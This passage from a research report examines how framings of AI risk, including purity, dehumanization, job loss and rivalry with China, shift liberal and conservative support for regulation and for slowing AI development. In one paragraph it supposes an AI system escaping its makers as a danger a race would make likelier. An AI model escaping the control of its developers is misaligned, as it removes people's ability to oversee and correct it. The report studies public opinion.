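The purity argument removed more than three-quarters of the gap between liberals and conservatives, mostly because liberals liked the argument less. The rise among conservatives was not statistically significant, and only about 54 of them were in the analysis. A second experiment, with 200 conservatives, added appeals to tradition and patriotism. The participants' average support was 6.23 with the conservative argument and 6.26 with the liberal one.

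Castelo and Ward suggest that the arguments might have worked better from a trusted conservative than from university researchers. Another possibility is that purity gives people more reason to fear AI than to welcome it, since a machine that imitates people is easy to see as unnatural.

Engagious tested something close to that idea in its focus groups of July and August 2026. The first script, that AI was making people dumber, did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber. The second, that AI was dehumanizing, scored much better. But it did slightly better with liberals than with conservatives, which isn't what one would expect from the theory of moral values.

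The most persuasive script began with present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face incident, and only after that raised the possibility of catastrophe and proposed rules. It also included an admission that all this sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, apparently because the films gave them a familiar comparison. The researchers had expected present problems to make future ones believable, but found that people also needed a real example of harm.

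Conservatives accepted regulation only grudgingly, and they preferred specific measures, such as a required "kill switch" or government testing of AI systems, to "more regulation" in general. As in the geoengineering result, the remedy affected how people received the argument. In the first round, participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a campaigner who wants those policies may not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity, just as the doubters in Bernauer and McGrath's study could support climate policy.

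Engagious doesn't say who paid for the research or how many people took part, and people in a room influence one another. Its findings therefore can't show how much any script would change opinion in either party.

### Why a China framing could work against a slowdown

Warnings that China could overtake the United States in AI, or use American chips against it, appeal to conservatives, who worried about this more than liberals did in the Engagious groups. The script's proposal for tighter controls on chip exports fits such a warning well because keeping chips from China directly addresses the fear.

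Slowing American development would help China catch up. Some of the conservative men in the groups raised this problem themselves, saying nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an audience considers AI an urgent danger and that 60 percent of those people, or 30 percent of the audience, want to slow it down. A message about China then raises the share who see an urgent danger to 70 percent, but only 35 percent of them want a slowdown, because the rest want to beat China to advanced AI. People who see an urgent danger and want a slowdown now make up only about 25 percent of the audience, but the message would look successful in a poll that measured only concern.

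The message need not have this effect if it describes a danger that neither country can control. An AI system that escapes its makers would threaten Americans and Chinese people alike, and a race would make such an escape more likely. Most of the conservative men who worried about China supported a binding international agreement, which would answer their objection. A campaigner who mentions China should therefore probably also mention an agreement, though this too needs testing.

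To test the effect of wording properly, researchers would randomly assign people to no warning or to a warning about extinction, loss of control, jobs, children or China. They would measure belief in the danger, support for a slowdown and support for beating China separately, and report the results by party. If about half of each party agrees with a statement beforehand, they would need roughly 3,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one message raises agreement by 5 points. They would need about 12,500 to detect a 5-point change in the party gap, and almost 38,000 to do so for all five warnings with a shared control group.

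Simulating the participants with a chatbot would be much cheaper, but the results may not show which warnings persuade people. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) put ten language models through four earlier experiments, including Bolsen and Druckman's on fracking and nanotubes, and none of the models closely reproduced the pattern of human answers. Most of the models were small or are now old. Newer ones may do better, but campaigners have good reason not to rely on them until someone shows that they do.
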